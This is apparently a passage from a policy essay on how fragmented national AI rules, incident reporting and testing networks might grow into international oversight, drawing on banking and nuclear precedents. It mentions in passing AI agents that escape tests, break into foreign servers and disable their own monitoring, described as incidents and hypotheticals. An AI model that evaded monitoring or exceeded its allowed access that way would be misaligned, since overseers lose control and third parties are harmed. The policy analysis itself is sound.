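Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a different figure, a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect, so nobody can test the projection. Fragmented rules do cost something, but neither figure is a good guide to how much they cost frontier developers.

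### Experiments without a control group

The main argument for having many regulators is that they can try different rules and learn from the results. An essay in Lawfare objects that state laws are not really experiments, because an experiment needs a testable hypothesis, data and an analysis of the results, whereas laws tend to stay in force unless legislators give them an expiry date.

This is a fair criticism, and frontier AI adds another problem. From 2028 Illinois will require audits while California and New York do not. Researchers cannot measure the effect of the audits by comparing developers across the three states, because the same few companies must obey all three laws. If an Illinois audit leads OpenAI to fix a fault, its Californian customers get the safer model too, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the audit.

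The states can still learn whether a rule is workable, though it would be much harder to learn which law prevents more disasters. Illinois will learn how much an audit costs, whether enough qualified auditors exist and how much of the auditors' reports developers try to redact. New York will learn whether companies can file useful reports within 72 hours. Congress would benefit from this evidence before writing a national law, and could collect it more systematically by requiring states and developers to publish comparable figures.

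### What falls between the rules

Several groups have built tools to make the growing number of AI rules easier to compare. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a taxonomy that would remain useful as individual laws change. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and advocacy groups, offers three tools called the AI Governance Stack, the AI Governance Map, and Anchors and Hooks. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* presents these three tools as a way to make AI governance more coherent.

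Maps can also show which subjects most governments have neglected. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) classifies more than 950 laws, standards and other documents by the risks they address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since used language models to extend this work into an interactive chart. CSET's summary of the findings, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, lists multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, among the least covered. For example, a buyer's agent in Frankfurt and a supplier's agent in Shenzhen might each pass its developer's tests and still cause harm together, and neither developer would have had a duty to test the combination.

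In a chart of documents, a voluntary guideline can fill the same square as a law with heavy fines. Such a chart also cannot easily show a power that no law grants. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to limit an early version of Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. CSIS observes that no authority could have forced it to do so. The three state laws still do not require a developer to withhold a model that it considers too dangerous. An early version of the RAISE Act did, but New York's legislators removed the clause. The EU can now restrict a model, but only in its own market.

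Incident reports also may not reach regulators in other countries. California's law allows officials to pass them to the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign regulators. Even if Australia, California and the EU all adopted the same definition and a 72-hour deadline, none would have to warn the others. If a developer's AI agent broke into computers in one country, the developer would report it there, assuming it knew whose computers they were. A neighbouring country whose systems had the same weakness might not be told.

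Regulators can also miss a pattern when each sees only some of the reports. Suppose five developers each have an agent that disables its monitoring in the same way, and each reports this to a different government. Each regulator might reasonably conclude that one company had made a mistake, and only someone who saw all five reports would know that the fault was common to the technology.

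## Can national oversight become a route back to international oversight?

When five regulators each hold one report of the same fault, the easiest remedy is to share the reports. Several writers think an international body could grow out of this kind of cooperation. National authorities would supply most of its rules, staff and evidence, so governments would lose little by starting with national oversight.

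### Domestic rules first, then an agency

Belfield proposed four institutions in 2024 and put domestic regulation first. The others are an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

National regulators would deal directly with companies on tasks such as reviewing plans for a training run and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The agency would write common minimum standards, check that countries and companies met them, and help members gain access to the technology. It would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised, and would pilot inspections of data centres much later.

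Countries would have an incentive to join because members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. A country could not avoid this restriction for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years.

The early steps have gone only partly to plan. Government institutes started testing frontier models and formed a network. But Belfield also built on reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and he expected the AI summits to produce the common standards. The chip agreement has a deeper problem because American companies design most of the best AI chips, which gives the US government the most leverage, and it opposes the agency. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control other essential parts of the supply chain, but they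 seem very unlikely to use that control against American developers.

Belfield thought an agency made up of US allies, without China, was the most likely version. It could still be useful, but it would leave out one of the two main host states.

### Several centres and no head

Polycentric governance, in which several authorities coordinate but none is in charge, needs less agreement at the start. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that global coordination is unrealistic for now, but that polycentric governance could begin within a single country.

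The central proposal is a registry of emergency plans. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the action is and what resources support it. The authority would then look for gaps in the plans and conflicts between them.

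Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a foreign government's server. The developer might plan to email a public inbox, while the foreign agency's plan relies on a phone call to its duty officer. In the Medicare case, Australian officials took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's email. A registry could reveal such a mismatch before an incident.

Two governments with registries could later compare them, or a single industry such as banking could run a cross-border pilot. Mengesha calls the principle "interoperability over uniformity". For example, two countries might keep different reporting deadlines but use the same form and severity scale.

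The scheme could easily become paperwork, a danger Mengesha acknowledges, because companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. One suggested remedy is a bond that a company forfeits if it does not act when its own trigger is met. Local schemes also may not spread. Mengesha says durable regimes often begin locally and expand, which is true of some famous ones, but local schemes that never spread leave less of a record.

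### What regulators could share

Common testing methods are the easiest place to start. If one institute gives a model five attempts at a task and another gives it fifty, their results may differ even though both did competent work. An agreed method lets officials in one country use test results from another.

Mutual recognition goes further, because one country accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own. This saves companies from repeating the same procedure, but it can take a long time to arrange, even between friendly governments with experienced regulators doing similar jobs. As part of a wider deal in 1998, the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. That part of the deal stalled, the two sides revised it in 2017, and the US regulator did not accept the inspectorates of all EU members until 2019.

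Governments have little to recognise yet for frontier models, since neither the US nor the British institute approves them. They could begin by accepting each other's test reports. The AI Office might, for instance, count a British test towards the outside evaluation that the EU's code calls for. An essay in IPS Journal by a former OECD official describes a principle from the OECD's anti-bribery convention that would help here. Under "functional equivalence", countries may use different laws as long as the outcomes are comparable. Officials assess each country, and the members approve the assessment by consensus minus one, so a single government cannot block it.

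A regulator that recognizes another's tests also accepts any mistakes in them. European authorities relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the crashes they insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement would need to give regulators a similar right to stop relying on a partner's tests.

To share incident reports across borders, regulators need the legal power to pass them on, which legislatures could grant with a short clause in national law. They also need common terms for describing incidents. Nuclear regulators rate events on a seven-level scale, and the International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Neither arrangement requires countries to have identical safety rules.

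Bilateral agreements can test this on a small scale. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and to explore staff exchanges. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a similar memorandum covering joint research, testing practice and exchanges. The memorandum does not appear to oblige either institute to warn the other about an incident.

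Pairs of agreements multiply quickly. If every country in a group of n signs one with every other, the number is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten national regulators would need 45 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, each with its own contacts and confidentiality terms. With a shared office, they would need only ten, one for each regulator. Having fewer agreements to manage could give governments a practical reason to set up a small secretariat, even if they don't want a world regulator.

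### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, is already such a group. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

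The network's new name leaves out "safety", and its work has become narrower too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. Members also published shorter papers, including one in which Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but for keeping dangerous biological or hacking test data secret.

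NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. It recommends always marking answers from different models in the same way. But evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may have to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that suits one may hide another's ability. The guidance also recommends checking a sample of the automated marking against human judgement and looking for signs that a model saw the questions during training.

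The guidance is useful, but it excludes the tests that matter most for the incidents of 2026: evaluations of agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The network plans to focus on agents next. The network cannot inspect a developer or certify a model, and it has produced no agreement to recognise members' results.

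Still, the guidance is a small example of the route working. It builds on a draft by the US standards agency, NIST, and a footnote mentions the EU code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. The AI Office could use the network's methods to judge whether a developer has met that requirement. A national document would then have gained some legal weight in Europe through an international group, without a treaty.

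Washington's support has limits. NIST (2026) announced that its testing centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every member presumably advocates for its own interests, but the phrase suggests that the United States sees the network more as a place to promote its own methods than as the start of an international authority.

### How bank supervisors came to cooperate

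Banking is the best precedent for building international oversight from national authorities. In June 1974 German officials closed Herstatt, a bank that traded heavily in foreign currency. Other banks had already paid it in German marks that day but had not yet received their dollars in New York. Each national supervisor had been watching its own banks, and none had covered this risk between countries. By the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up what became the Basel Committee.

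The Committee started by settling who should supervise a bank's foreign branches. It has never had legal power. Its members agree on standards and then write them into national law.

Countries did not agree on a common rule for bank capital until 1988. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After several Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts, Congress told US regulators to require banks to hold more capital. American banks complained that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, would undercut them. In January 1987 US and British regulators agreed on a shared measure, which raised the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan joined within months, and in July 1988 the Basel Committee adopted a minimum of 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

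This history reverses the race argument, because stricter rules at home gave the United States a reason to want them abroad. A deal between two countries with large markets then persuaded a third. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, American developers might similarly start lobbying for foreign rivals to face the same audits.

The 2008 financial crisis then exposed serious gaps in the rules. In April 2009 governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks across the whole financial system. In December 2010 the Basel Committee agreed on much stricter capital rules, known as Basel III. Countries have been slow to carry them out. Britain, for example, postponed the last main parts to January 2027.

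The comparison with AI fails in several ways. IPS Journal argues that the Basel Committee works because its members are officials with roughly the same mandate, whereas few countries even have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or sanction companies. Nobody can calculate a figure for a model's danger comparable to a bank's capital, which accountants can calculate even though banks learned to make it look better. The committee's early members were also allies, led by two countries that wanted a common rule, and China joined only in 2009. The two main countries that host AI developers are rivals, and neither is asking for common limits on its developers.

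### What Chernobyl changed

Nuclear power is a harder case because cooperation had to include Cold War rivals. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield notes that it agreed its model for broader inspections only in the early 1970s. These inspections are meant to detect material diverted to weapons. The safety of power plants remained almost entirely a national responsibility.

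On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not alert other governments, which began to learn of the accident two days later, when workers at a Swedish plant detected radioactive contamination. By September states had negotiated a treaty that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A later treaty on power plant safety, which took effect in 1996, leaves licensing and inspection to each country's regulator but requires governments to report on their plants and answer one another's questions at regular meetings.

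| Shock | First joint step | Common rules |
|---|---|---|
| Herstatt closes, June 1974 | Basel Committee, about six months later | Capital standard, 14 years later |
| Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, seven months later | Basel III agreed, 27 months later |
| Chernobyl explodes, April 1986 | Notification treaty, five months later | Safety treaty in force, ten and a half years later |

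In all three cases governments took a first step within about seven months but needed years to agree on rules. Basel III came fastest, probably because a committee had already been writing bank rules for more than three decades. In December 2026, about five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there was still no comparable duty to notify other governments. The incidents differ greatly in scale. Chernobyl killed around 30 people within months and forced more than 100,000 from their homes.

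Radiation also revealed the accident to neighbouring countries, but an AI intrusion may leave nothing for them to detect. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI went back through its logs. Nuclear regulators had licensed every civilian power plant and knew where each one was, whereas an AI developer can start an experiment without telling anyone.

The precedent is even weaker for inspections. Most IAEA inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only through voluntary agreements. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to inspect the countries leading in AI. Belfield adds that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Frontier developers could raise the same objection about their training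 methods.

### Waiting for a crisis

Both of these histories began with shocks, so a shock might also end the deadlock over AI. Wilkinson and colleagues make this argument for Chatham House and test it on three past crises.

Their example of success is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, officials broadly understood how it spread, and finance ministries and central banks could act quickly through existing institutions. Many poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

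WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A lone researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain then strengthened its central response to cyberattacks, and the episode helped states say more clearly that hospitals are off limits. It produced few international institutions, because nobody had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

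Covid-19 is a warning that even a global disaster may not lead to strong international oversight. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. Yet governments argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and reached a pandemic agreement whose key parts are missing or non-binding.

One success, one mostly national reform and one failure do not show that crises reliably lead to cooperation, and Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim they do. They say cooperation is most likely when the harm falls evenly on the major powers, has a clear cause and strikes a field with respected experts and working institutions. The summer of 2026 met few of these conditions and looked more like WannaCry than the 2008 financial crisis. The harm was uneven and fairly small, and everyone could blame one company.

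Their advice is to prepare before the next one:

- Draft agreements in advance. Diplomats had a text on phasing down certain refrigerant gases years before governments were ready to adopt it, in Kigali in 2016.
- Give AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, with money to match.
- Write emergency powers into national law, with defined triggers and review by courts.
- Build ways to shut systems down, and form teams of experts from allied countries who can respond together.
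- Set up hotlines and rehearse with realistic scenarios.

Most of this is work for national governments, and it would be worth doing even if no treaty followed.

The main objection is that frightened governments often protect themselves first. During the pandemic the EU introduced controls on vaccine exports, and India halted most of its exports when infections surged at home. The June directive against Anthropic, which restricted access by nationality, suggests that governments could restrict AI in the same way. A larger emergency might lead the US government to cut off foreign users altogether or to take control of the leading developers.

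Officials can respond to a crisis less hastily if they have a text written calmly beforehand, but preparation does much less to reduce nationalism. An AI disaster will probably begin at one company in one country. If that country is the United States or China, the other will be tempted to treat the disaster as proof of bad faith. A crisis may still help bring about international oversight, but relying on one means accepting the damage without knowing whether countries will cooperate afterward.

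### Why temporary arrangements may last

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, thinks an international body is getting harder to create. He argues that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no technical presence where companies build and test frontier models. Meanwhile, developers and their host governments are making their own arrangements, and once these exist, extending them will be easier than building a multilateral alternative. His example is the partial return of Mythos 5 in June, when the White House let roughly a hundred American institutions use a model whose effects reach people everywhere.

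There are good reasons to expect this hardening. A government that sees models early has an advantage that it would lose by sharing that access. Developers that have built secure procedures for one set of officials will not want to build them again for another. Secrecy may matter most. The US government uses classified benchmarks to assess models' hacking ability, so it would have to declassify them or write new ones before sharing its methods with an international body, even if both sides wanted to cooperate.

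Countries can also withdraw from international agreements after making them. According to IPS Journal, governments agreed on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large companies in 2021, but President Trump withdrew the United States as soon as he returned to office.

But national arrangements do not always shut other countries out. Bank supervisors had worked purely domestically for decades before they began cooperating internationally in 1974, and Britain tests American models although it hosts few frontier developers. A testing agreement can expand to other countries if it lets an institute share its findings with partners, but probably can't if it restricts those findings to a single government. Because most of these agreements are new and voluntary, governments can still easily choose terms that allow sharing.

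Accascina's remedy assumes that extension is possible. He proposes that the UN set up a small evaluation unit, using technical facilities it already owns, and invite developers to give it the same voluntary access they give the UK and US. He thinks developers would gain a credential the whole world could trust. Some might agree, but another export directive like the one in June could shut out the UN's foreign testers.
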